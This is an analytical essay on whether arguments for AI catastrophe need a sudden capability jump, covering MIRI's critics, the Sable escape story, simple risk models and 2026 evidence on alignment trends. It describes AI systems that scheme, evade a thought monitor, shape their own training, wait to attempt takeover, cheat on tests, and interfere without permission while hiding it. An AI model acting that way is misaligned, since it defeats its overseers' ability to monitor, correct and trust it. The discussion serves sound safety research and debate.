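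The critic's other complaint was about vague terms, such as "far" outside the training distribution and "sufficiently powerful". If "sufficiently powerful" means powerful enough to make alignment fail, then "alignment fails in a sufficiently powerful system" cannot be refuted. It becomes a forecast only when someone says how powerful that is. The critic granted that the step-by-step approach might fail too, and thought this depended on how capable a system people could build before their methods stopped working. Yudkowsky does not estimate that level of capability in *AGI Ruin*.

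## Whether the argument needs a sudden jump in capabilities

If AI progress is gradual, developers can practice on a long series of systems before they run one that could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think the developers would still fail. Some critics answer that this makes sense only if capabilities jump at the last moment, making the practice nearly useless.

Christiano charged Yudkowsky with confusing having one critical try with being unable to learn before it. Yudkowsky does not make this mistake, since he grants that weaker systems will provide information. But he still has to show that this information will not be enough, and Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives several reasons to doubt that.

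Christiano writes that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for understanding neural networks that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. They can therefore work on alignment by trial and error, as people do in other fields. But they lack the pressure that engineers face to find out why a bridge fell down, because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Christiano concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science much less.

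He expects AI to transform the world beyond recognition within years, and possibly months, of first having a large impact. But he also expects intermediate stages. He thinks that before an AI could easily overpower humanity with molecular nanotechnology, earlier systems would have either killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. AI systems would also gradually get better at improving AI, and any system that could double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research too.

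One reviewer of Christiano's list agreed that Yudkowsky is often overconfident but doubted that trial and error would teach researchers enough in time. The reviewer argued that experiments are most valuable when people have a theory for interpreting the results and extending them to new cases, and nobody has such a theory for neural networks. The reviewer added that AI might speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because developers can state the goals of capabilities research more precisely and so train AI to pursue them. Finally, the reviewer argued that alignment is a narrow target, like designing a working rocket, so ignorance lowers the chance of success. If rocket designers overlook something, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to be unusually efficient.

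These are good reasons to worry, but they don't show how much researchers would fail to learn. Rocket engineers, for example, overlooked many things and learned from the explosions.

In his answer to the same review, Yudkowsky restated his view that people can't solve alignment by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping the good behavior carries over. He thinks guessing a solution "even with some safe weak lesser tries is still impossibly hard", and that humanity should stop and raise human intelligence before going further. His disagreement with Christiano is therefore about how much the earlier tries help.

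### Jumps, explosions and steep curves

A jump in capabilities occurs when a new system is far more capable than its predecessor. An intelligence explosion, however fast, doesn't require one, since each system could be close in capability to the one before. Human engineers could also cause a jump without an intelligence explosion, by finding a better design.

Soares distinguished several kinds of sudden progress years before he wrote about the sharp left turn. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), he says his main point is that developers will build AI in different ways and some designs will improve very steeply when they first start to work, not that a single AI's intelligence will leap while it learns. Google's search engine, for example, improved steeply between not working at all and working a little. DeepMind created AlphaZero by reworking the design of an earlier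 Go program so that it learned faster, not just by training that program slightly more. Soares expected that a new system would sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon".

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, replied that when she discusses discontinuities she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. By her definition, Soares was predicting a jump, so critics who associate MIRI with sudden progress are remembering correctly. But people can expect a jump without resting their whole argument on it, just as an engineer may expect an earthquake and also think that a building would collapse without one.

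The reviewer of Christiano's list also explained how progress could accelerate sharply without a jump. Christiano had modeled AI progress as growth that feeds on itself. If x is the level of capability, k measures how strongly AI contributes to its own improvement, and T is the date at which the curve shoots up towards infinity, then:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1 / (k(T − t))

The formula describes only the approach to T, since no real quantity becomes infinite. The reviewer suggested that AI designed specifically for self-improvement might follow a second curve of this kind, which starts lower and later overtakes the first.

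Suppose k is 1 and T is year 20 on the old curve, while k is 4 and T is year 12.5 on the new one. The new curve starts at 0.02, below the old one's 0.05. Both reach 0.1 in year 10, and capability follows the new curve from then on. The level of capability doesn't jump, but it starts rising four times as fast, and the explosion comes in year 12.5 instead of year 20. Someone who had measured only the level of capability up to year 10 would have seen a smooth curve and wrongly forecast the explosion for year 20.

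### What Collier thought the book needed

The 2025 dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* began with Collier's review. She considered fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability, central to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that extinction is nearly inevitable, and complained that they give it two sentences in the introduction. They write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier thought this made sense only if a superintelligence would be so unlike existing AI that we could learn nothing about it from studying existing AI. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she wrote, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She also reported that Yudkowsky had denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff when he responded to an earlier version of her review.

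Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He and Yudkowsky both consider an intelligence explosion at least somewhat likely, but Harms thinks the book's main argument works without one. In his view, however fast capabilities grow, AI minds would be alien and opaque, training would give them unintended goals, and power would be useful for nearly any goal. He says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their takeover story about an AI that cannot improve itself much until humans have lost control. He also objects that Collier treats "continuous" as if it meant "slow".

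Harms mainly replied that earlier work with weaker AI would not give people a second attempt at the final alignment task. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid on course for Earth, and there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers have launched many spacecraft, and that experience helps to the extent that the earlier problems resemble this one. They still get only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. Harms accepted that a long period of work with weaker AI could improve people's skill at alignment, much as fighting weak enemies in a game prepares a player for the strongest one.

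He thought Collier had also misdescribed Yudkowsky's opinion of current research. On his reading, Yudkowsky considers the work insufficient rather than irrelevant. Soares confirmed this in a comment on *The title is reasonable*, Raemon's 2025 defense of the book. Soares wrote that people "predictably won't learn enough" beforehand to move safely from the stage where they can learn from a mistake to the stage where a mistake is final.

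Collier conceded that she had considered several ways to describe the book's assumption and had chosen the most extreme, which was inaccurate. She no longer maintained that the argument needs an intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that current techniques will fail assumes that those techniques tell us little about superintelligence. Without the discontinuity, she found their case "maybe plausible" but could not see how it could be certain.

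Harms's asteroid example is a counterexample to Collier's original claim, since it shows that people can have only one attempt without a sudden jump in capabilities. It is not a counterexample to the revised claim, because engineers who had already deflected ten smaller asteroids might be very likely to deflect the eleventh, even with only one attempt at it.

### The overnight change in Sable

Much of the argument then turned to the book's story of how Sable, an AI, escapes from Galvanic, the company that trained it. A new technique called parallel scaling makes Sable more intelligent when it runs on more processors. Galvanic has it work on hard math problems for sixteen hours overnight. The company has trained Sable not to escape or improve itself, and a weaker AI monitors its thoughts. While working, Sable develops a new way of thinking that the monitor cannot follow. It decides to escape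 and influences its own training so that this intention survives in later versions.

Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2025), called parallel scaling, the new technique Yudkowsky and Soares include, a "deus ex machina". Many people who worry about AI expect competing systems to improve over several years, but with this technique a single AI suddenly turns from safe to dangerous. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares should have either defended the technique as likely or left it out. He believed that they really do imagine an AI that "wakes up" and becomes frightening too fast for anyone to notice. He had argued with them about this before without understanding their reasons, so he referred readers to Soares's essay on the sharp left turn.

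Collier likewise read the story as one in which the AI, Sable, gains a completely new ability and desire overnight. A commenter answered that Sable had always had its basic ability, which is to keep looking for ways to solve a problem until one works. Real models had already rewritten tests to pass them, and Sable does the same kind of thing with more computing power.

Another defender of the book listed more continuities. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI models had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024, so Sable's thoughts are "not really" unprecedented. Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had introduced reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words. The defender added that a single generation of real models can combine several large advances. Developers had taught recent models to use software tools, trained them to reason at length before answering, and generated training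 data with other models. The defender thought Galvanic's three advances were, by comparison, unusual but not magical.

Collier replied that proposing self-improvement when a user asks about it is very different from doing it unprompted during training, which no earlier model in the story does. The defender agreed that this was a new capability and "in some sense discontinuous", but the two still disagreed about whether such a limited discontinuity made the story unrealistic.

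Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, made the case for a jump more concretely in a comment on *The title is reasonable*. In the story, Galvanic's engineers are impressed when Sable proves some modest theorems, but Sable could easily prove the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Greenblatt estimated that this would cost only about $3 million in computing. He argued that a company could underestimate its own system so badly only if capabilities had jumped or each generation had hidden more of its ability than the last. He also found it odd that AI had hardly changed the world of the story. If somewhat weaker systems already existed, people should have been using them for all kinds of work, including safety research.

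Greenblatt preferred *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters whom Alexander had helped, though even that was faster than he expected. Raemon answered that a smooth trend consists of many individual advances, some of them large. Parallel scaling could be one of these, as reasoning at length before answering had been. Raemon also thought the two stories had different purposes. In *AI 2027* people willingly hand over power, while Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that an AI could win even if nobody gave it power.

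One commenter accepted that Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and also defeats the monitor, but observed that the second effect doesn't depend on the first. An update could have scrambled Sable's reasoning so that the monitor could no longer interpret it, without making Sable any more capable. Similarly, if an earnest AI with a humorless overseer learned to be sarcastic, its words would look much the same, but the overseer would misunderstand them. Oversight can therefore break down without a sudden jump in capabilities, which supports the breakdown claim even if progress is gradual.

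The crucial failure in the story coincides with a jump in ability, so the story doesn't show what would happen without one and can't settle whether the argument needs it. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate reason to think that gradual progress would also end badly.

### When failure becomes final

The best reply to the demand for a jump is that capabilities can rise smoothly while the consequences of failure change abruptly. A dam may hold back a slowly rising river for weeks without any harm to the town below, until the water rises slightly higher and goes over the top. Similarly, one AI might be slightly too weak to take over and the next slightly strong enough, so developers could survive misalignment in the first but not in the second.

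Yudkowsky made this case to Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, with a story about a dragon in which everything happens gradually. Shlegeris's side of the exchange appears in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a 2025 post that collects remarks by several critics of the book. As Shlegeris understood it, Yudkowsky was arguing that the problems change crucially once AIs are able to take over, however gradual progress may be. Shlegeris answered that this could be true only if researchers could not have found important phenomena in weaker models, even by looking harder. The slow growth in the story therefore made it more important to ask what researchers could learn from the weaker models.

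Shlegeris also complained that the people he was debating "constantly vacillate" between saying that something is true and saying that it would be true even if capabilities increased gradually. This would be equivocation if one person defended the second claim with evidence for the first. For instance, someone who says that gradual progress would not help cannot support this by predicting that AI will improve too fast for anyone to test it. But Shlegeris was describing several people, so his complaint alone doesn't show that Yudkowsky equivocated.

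The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whom the same post quotes, thought the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not. He cited Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that the greatest difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". Barak took this to mean before and after a threshold of intelligence. It could also mean before and after the point at which an AI can win, which is how Soares used the words in the discussion of Raemon's post. An AI could reach that point without a leap in intelligence.

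The transition to being able to take over could still be less sharp than the dam analogy suggests. Collier pointed out that whether an AI can take over depends on the world as well as on the AI. An AI might outperform every human expert and still be unable to defeat humanity by itself, for example because it would need biological experiments that take time, or because people and other AI systems would resist. AIs across a wide range of capability might attempt a takeover and fail, and survivors could learn a great deal from a failed attempt.

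An AI that expects a takeover attempt to fail today but succeed next year has a reason to wait. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that thousands of AIs might be waiting for "a calculated day" when a change of strategy would succeed militarily. Waiting would make the threshold sharper, because the chance of a successful takeover could rise gradually while the first attempt came late and without warning.

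Christiano doubts part of this picture, arguing that training constantly rewards impressive results and so would weed out AIs that conceal their abilities. He expects that before anyone has an AI that can develop nanotechnology, people will have had one that did something slightly less impressive. But his argument doesn't rule out an AI that shows everything it can do and hides only its intentions. Doing excellent work would help such an AI gain trust.

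A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* described a possible case in which earlier systems have long been scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that their developers would reject, and the developers think their methods work because nothing has gone wrong. The first real test of all that earlier work comes when they run a version that can take over. The post's author objected that no other kind of safety works like this. Engineers steadily improve car safety without solving it once and for all, and it only has to be good enough.

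Another commenter replied with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened a seal in one of its boosters. Engineers can improve a seal step by step, but on each flight it either holds or fails. But shuttles had flown many times before, and engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. The disaster shows that a sudden failure can follow gradual changes, but also that earlier results may contain a warning.

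### One critical try, very different risks

A simple model shows how little the single critical try settles by itself. Suppose that a misaligned system would be fatal and that, if developers learned nothing beforehand, the critical try would have a 0.8 chance of failing. They first build six weaker generations. Each one lets them find and remove a share f of the remaining flaws, and the chance of failure falls in proportion:

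P(failure) = 0.8 × (1 − f)⁶

Now suppose that some flaws cannot show themselves until an AI is able to take over. If these account for 0.24 of the original 0.8, practice can reduce only the other 0.56:

P(failure) = 0.24 + 0.56 × (1 − f)⁶

| Share of visible flaws that each generation removes | Chance of failure if all flaws are visible | Chance of failure if 0.24 is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
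| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Every case has exactly one critical try and equally gradual progress, yet the chance of failure ranges from 80 percent to about 1 percent. Christiano is therefore right to distinguish having one critical try from being unable to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky is also right that gradual progress alone doesn't make people safe, because they remain in great danger if they learn nothing from the six generations or if many flaws stay invisible.

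More time helps only with the visible flaws. Suppose slower progress allows twelve generations instead of six, and each generation removes a fifth of the visible flaws that remain. If all the flaws are visible, the chance of failure falls from 0.21 to 0.05. If invisible flaws contribute 0.24 to the chance of failure, it falls only from 0.39 to 0.28. A commenter on *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's case, asked whether having three years to work with nearly human-level AI would change the conclusion. In this model, the answer depends on how much people learn in those years and how much of the risk comes from flaws they cannot see.

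A sudden jump in capabilities would increase the risk in two ways. First, it would leave fewer generations in which to remove flaws. If each generation removed half of the visible flaws, skipping the last three of six generations would raise the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.10. Second, some flaws that would have been visible in the skipped systems would no longer be visible. A jump therefore strengthens the argument for catastrophe, but the risk can be high without one.

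The model's assumption that new systems bring no new flaws favors optimists in one respect. Suppose that each generation removes half of the old flaws but adds new ones that raise the chance of failure by 0.1. After six generations the chance of failure would be about 0.21, and it would never fall below 0.2, however long the practice lasted. Developers would have to improve their methods faster than the problems grew.

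Near-certainty is much harder to reach. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 0.99 instead of 0.8 and is still above 0.95 after six generations. If all the flaws are visible, each generation can remove no more than about 0.7 percent of them. If each generation removes half of the visible flaws, about 96 percent of all the flaws must be invisible. Someone who is nearly certain of failure under gradual progress must therefore believe that people will learn almost nothing useful or that almost everything important will stay hidden. A large enough jump would be one reason to believe that almost everything important will stay hidden. Without such a jump, Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason, so Collier's revised objection has force against near-certainty even though it fails against a high risk.

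### How much people could learn

Soares gives reasons to expect f to be small. In the discussion of *The title is reasonable*, he doubts that large amounts of work by weaker AIs would add up to a solution, that identifying problems would enable people to fix them, and that people could tell when an approach was on the right track. He also expects AI companies to be careless. He observes that people once insisted nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, but that developers now train AI on internet-connected servers.

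His opponents think that f could grow as AI improves. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who complains that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, between current models and strong superintelligence. In his view, people would first align an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on, so they would not have to align a superintelligence by themselves. He thinks this could happen even if the whole transition took only months or years.

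Greenblatt similarly thinks people could probably use trial and error to align AIs that are slightly better than humans at safety research, and that these AIs could then align their successors or gain more time for the work. He adds that "doable doesn't mean easy". In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris recommends the book to general readers but isn't persuaded of its thesis. He says much will have changed by the time anyone can build a superintelligence. He doesn't consider it obvious that the changes will be enough, but he thinks they substantially reduce the risk.

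This chain is weak if one of the early AIs is scheming, because people may then be asking it to inspect a successor that it would like to help. Greenblatt acknowledges that scheming is harder to study than most problems because a schemer tries to avoid detection. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and lead author of its 2025 safety plan, answered that much useful research doesn't need a real schemer. Researchers can develop better ways to supervise AI and read its internal workings, and they can test restraints on models they deliberately made malicious. Shlegeris cautioned that it was unclear whether this progress would reduce the risk from scheming.

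The invisible share could also be large without any deception. Harms suggests that an AI with no prospect of taking over might not think about it, because doing so would be useless. Its successor might be the first to put much effort into scheming because it was the first that could benefit. Inspecting the earlier AI's thoughts would not reveal a plan, because it wouldn't have one. Harms calls it a hard question whether the first dangerous AI will differ from its predecessors in this way. He says the uncertainty makes him more worried, but his argument doesn't depend on the answer.

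Gradual progress may be evidence about f. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, suggested to Greenblatt that if research on capabilities yields less and less for the same effort, research on safety probably does too. For example, small experiments might reveal little about large systems, which would slow both kinds of research. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but noted that if intelligence has a small, simple core that people can discover largely by theory, progress could be fast and alignment harder. If Lifland is right, people would tend to learn less from each generation in worlds with more generations before the critical try. In the model, twelve generations that each remove a tenth of the visible flaws leave about 28 percent of them, slightly more than the 26 percent left by six generations that each remove a fifth.

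## What evidence from AI models says about each reading

As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet run a model that could take over if it were misaligned, so researchers can't observe the critical try. But the lag, breakdown and collapse claims also have implications for weaker models, and by late 2026 researchers had published enough measurements to check some of those implications.

### What each claim predicts

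The lag claim predicts a gap that researchers can measure within a single model. Suppose they test a model in familiar and unfamiliar situations, and record how often it completes its tasks and how often it behaves as its developers intended. For each of these they can calculate:

carry-over = rate in unfamiliar situations / rate in familiar situations

If the model completes 90 percent of familiar tasks and 81 percent of unfamiliar ones, its capabilities have a carry-over of 0.90. If it behaves as intended 98 percent of the time in familiar situations and 78 percent in unfamiliar ones, its alignment has a lower carry-over, about 0.80, so the lag claim is true of this model. A newer model could behave better than its predecessor in both kinds of situation and still have the same gap, so rising alignment scores don't refute the lag claim.

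The breakdown claim predicts that some methods will stop helping as developers apply them to increasingly capable models. The collapse claim predicts that many methods will fail at the same transition, too late for anyone to repair them. It doesn't predict trouble before that transition, and Soares expected earlier systems to score better and better.

| Observation | Lag | Breakdown | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
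| Alignment scores rise with each generation | Little bearing | Weak evidence against | Little bearing |
| Skills carry over better than good behavior | Direct support | Weak support | Weak support |
| One method fails on stronger models and others hold | Some support | Direct support | Weak support |
| Many methods fail at one small step in capabilities | Some support | Direct support | Strong support |
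| All methods survive a great leap in capabilities | Evidence against | Evidence against | Strong evidence against |

Most of these observations fit more than one claim. The collapse claim implies the other two, so evidence for either of them makes the collapse claim slightly more probable. Only simultaneous failure would favor it over a series of separate breakdowns.

### Alignment across generations

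In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike reported that models had become markedly better behaved. He relies on automated audits, in which one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the transcript. He calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. Early in 2025 he had been nervous because models trained with heavy reinforcement learning often cheated on programming tests or lied. On the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period.

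The models might have behaved well only because they recognized the tests. Leike thinks this had some effect but explains little of the improvement. Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice it was being tested, and the finished model was both less aware of testing and less misaligned.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) measured something narrower, how often models declined to continue a course of misaligned actions when placed partway through it as if they had begun it themselves. GPT-5.2 declined about 94 percent of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58 percent. Release date predicted the results better than size did. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, scored about 15 points higher than the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet, probably because its safety training was more recent. This suggests that the improvement depends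 on what developers do and doesn't come automatically with capability. The models admitted the earlier misbehavior much less often, about 48 percent of the time for Claude 4.5 Opus and less than 10 percent for most models.

Anthropic's own assessments in 2026 show alignment improving overall, with setbacks. In Section 4a of the report that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". In June, it rated the successor, Mythos 5, about level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 better aligned than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. More capable models were often better aligned. For example, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures but fell short of recent Opus and Mythos models, which are more capable.

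Outside testing has been less favorable. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which models run a simulated business. Andon Labs had already reported deceptive and power-seeking behavior by Mythos Preview, and then found that Opus 4.8 behaved better. It judged Claude Fable 5 a partial step back, although Fable 5 is a version of the model that Anthropic had rated about level with Opus 4.8.

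In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched deliberately for failures and found no steady trend. In one simulated research project, Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. They warn against ranking models on so few runs. A count of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent. The Claude models all disclosed what they had done, while Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

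So measured alignment has mostly improved, though how much depends on the test. None of these studies compares how well skill carries over with how well good behavior does in the same model, so they leave the lag claim largely untested.

### Methods that fade and methods that last

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes closer to testing generalization. AI models learn from internet text that contains many stories about AI turning on people, which might teach them to behave the same way. If so, stories about well-behaved AI might help. OpenAI tested this idea on a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models.

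The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, and another on the same number in which they choose the misaligned one. A third copy skipped this stage, called midtraining because it comes between the initial training on text and the later training for specific abilities. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents. They ended up about equally capable.

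On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good examples scored highest and the copy trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. The difference was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the documents slightly less. In realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

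The method therefore had an effect close to its training data but not farther away. The lag claim predicts this kind of failure, but the study didn't make a matching measurement of how far a newly trained skill would generalize. It also tested only one model size, so it can't show that greater capability caused the failure. The effect of the bad examples faded as well, so the experiment found no special weakness in good behavior. Scores on nearly all the conversation tests rose during the reasoning training, although that training rewarded only correct answers.

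Another result counts against a general breakdown. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used AI agents as alignment researchers to look for training methods that would reduce ten common failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger than the one they had developed it on, and it held up in a separate audit with longer conversations. But one method working after one increase in size does not refute the breakdown claim, which requires only that some methods fail.

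Other research suggests that greater capability can make a training problem worse. Self-distillation adds information to a model's prompt, then trains the model to give the resulting answers without it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeated this process on six models from the same family, with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The prompts were harmful requests, and the added information was only a fixed cue, "Excellent". The larger the model, the more its misalignment increased. The paper's explanation is that larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, so the process changes them more. The smaller models also started out more willing to comply with harmful requests, which left them less room to get worse. The experiment is a small version of the drift that worries Byrnes, though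 it falls well short of the open-ended learning he has in mind.

In 2026, research on weakening oversight and several incidents in which AI agents got around restrictions added to the evidence for the breakdown claim. That year, Anthropic wrote that it becomes harder to improve monitoring and reduce reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) as models advance.

### Failures that spread

For alignment to collapse, many kinds of good behavior have to fail together. The best evidence that they can fail together is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways.

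*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found that the larger ones deteriorated more. Size correlated with deterioration at 0.67, accounting for about 45 percent of the variation. Most of this effect came from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the smallest models hardly changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight openly available models and found no clear relationship with size. The results may be compatible, since models such as the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 are far smaller than those that produced most of the effect in the first study. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest of the eight, changed the least, though Qwen may have done so only because the training technique had little effect on it.

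*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also found that several kinds of behavior got worse together. This matters for the collapse claim because it suggests that they share a cause inside the model, like the ten safeguards that all fail if an AI learns to recognize tests. But a shared cause could also help developers, since training that improved one kind of behavior might improve the others.

In other respects, these experiments are unlike a sharp left turn. Researchers caused the misalignment on purpose, and the models did not become more capable as it spread. All eight gave incoherent answers more often, and two lost more than five percentage points on capability tests. The misalignment also isn't necessarily permanent. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that researchers misaligned and then realigned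 with further training, and the models' self-assessments changed accordingly.

Collapse might also require an AI to pursue the wrong goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests for this by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency. If a model answers a question wrongly ten times, its errors are mostly bias if it always picks the same wrong option and mostly variance if it picks a different one each time. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make mostly bias errors, while errors from variance would look more like industrial accidents. As models improved, the share of error due to variance changed differently depending on how hard the task was. The paper therefore gives no general support to the idea that failures turn into the pursuit of a single wrong goal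 as models become more capable.

### How smoothly capabilities have grown

Measurements of capabilities bear on whether a sudden jump is likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks mostly involve software and that METR estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

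According to METR (2026), the longest horizons rose smoothly between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve like that in Christiano's model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. If a new leading model appeared every three months at that pace, each would manage tasks about 1.8 times as long as its predecessor. This is very fast, but it looks more like the approximate continuity that Google DeepMind assumes than a single leap.

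The estimated pace seems fairly reliable. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

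But a smooth rise in time horizon isn't necessarily a smooth rise in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the time horizon could hide a change in how fast the underlying ability is growing.

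The time horizon also covers only some kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on METR's tests of judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses could matter for plans to use AI in alignment research, which often requires this kind of judgment.

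Progress may also be speeding up because AI is helping to build AI, though faster progress of this kind is not in itself a jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. Its main estimate, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

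The evidence on capabilities therefore gives little support to the idea of a sudden leap, at least in public models and on tasks that computers can check. It doesn't show whether a model whose capabilities grew gradually would stay aligned once it could take over.

### Two interpretations of the same record

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Boaz Barak accepts that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but he thinks alignment is not improving fast enough for the rising stakes. Models still sometimes act dishonestly, cheat to get high scores, and give in to users who try to trick them. The graphs show his intuitions rather than data.

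A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. Suppose a new model fails half as often in consequential decisions but makes ten times as many of them. If each failure does the same damage, the total damage rises fivefold. Anthropic similarly thought that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model to date but likely posed a greater alignment-related risk than any of its earlier models.

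Barak describes a gap between the alignment that models have and the alignment that their uses require. The lag claim is about how well alignment carries over to new situations compared with capabilities. Citing Barak's gap as evidence for the lag claim would confuse the two, since the gap could grow even if alignment, measured as a proportion, carried over perfectly well.

Barak thinks models have arguably passed the point where people can reliably supervise them at scale. If so, the breakdown claim is already true of at least one method, human supervision. But alignment has continued to improve, which he attributes partly to models not scheming or colluding much, so that developers can use some models to monitor others. He considers this perhaps the best news in AI safety so far. Using models to replace human supervision therefore depends on their continuing not to scheme or collude much.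 If they did start to scheme, he writes, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already understand their situation quite well.

Other optimists go further and argue that alignment is happening by default, meaning that companies' current training methods will probably be enough. Yudkowsky expects the opposite. These optimists say that more reinforcement learning has made models better at following their developers' intentions, and that many apparent failures are misunderstandings. In one experiment, for example, an AI trader used inside information after its managers stressed how much they needed a good result, but it almost never did so when its instructions clearly forbade it. Critics answer that models still invent quotations and conceal unfinished work, even when users plainly ask them not to.

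These optimists treat the sharp left turn as the most serious objection to their view. They accept that current models may be too weak to take over, but point out that these models are also bad at hiding their reasoning. They argue that if the models wanted power, people should already have seen them planning to take it, and that it would be odd for such thoughts to appear suddenly later. A common reply is that a chess program doesn't steer towards good endgames until it can distinguish them from bad ones, and similarly an AI might not seek power until it understood how power would help.

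The chess reply shows that a late change is possible, not that it is likely. Good behavior so far is still evidence against a collapse, though weak evidence if models would behave much the same before one. Suppose someone gives the collapse claim a 20 percent probability and thinks the observed improvement had a 70 percent chance of happening if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false. The improvement should lower that probability to about 16 percent. Optimists can justify a larger reduction only by showing that a future collapse would probably have left signs by now.

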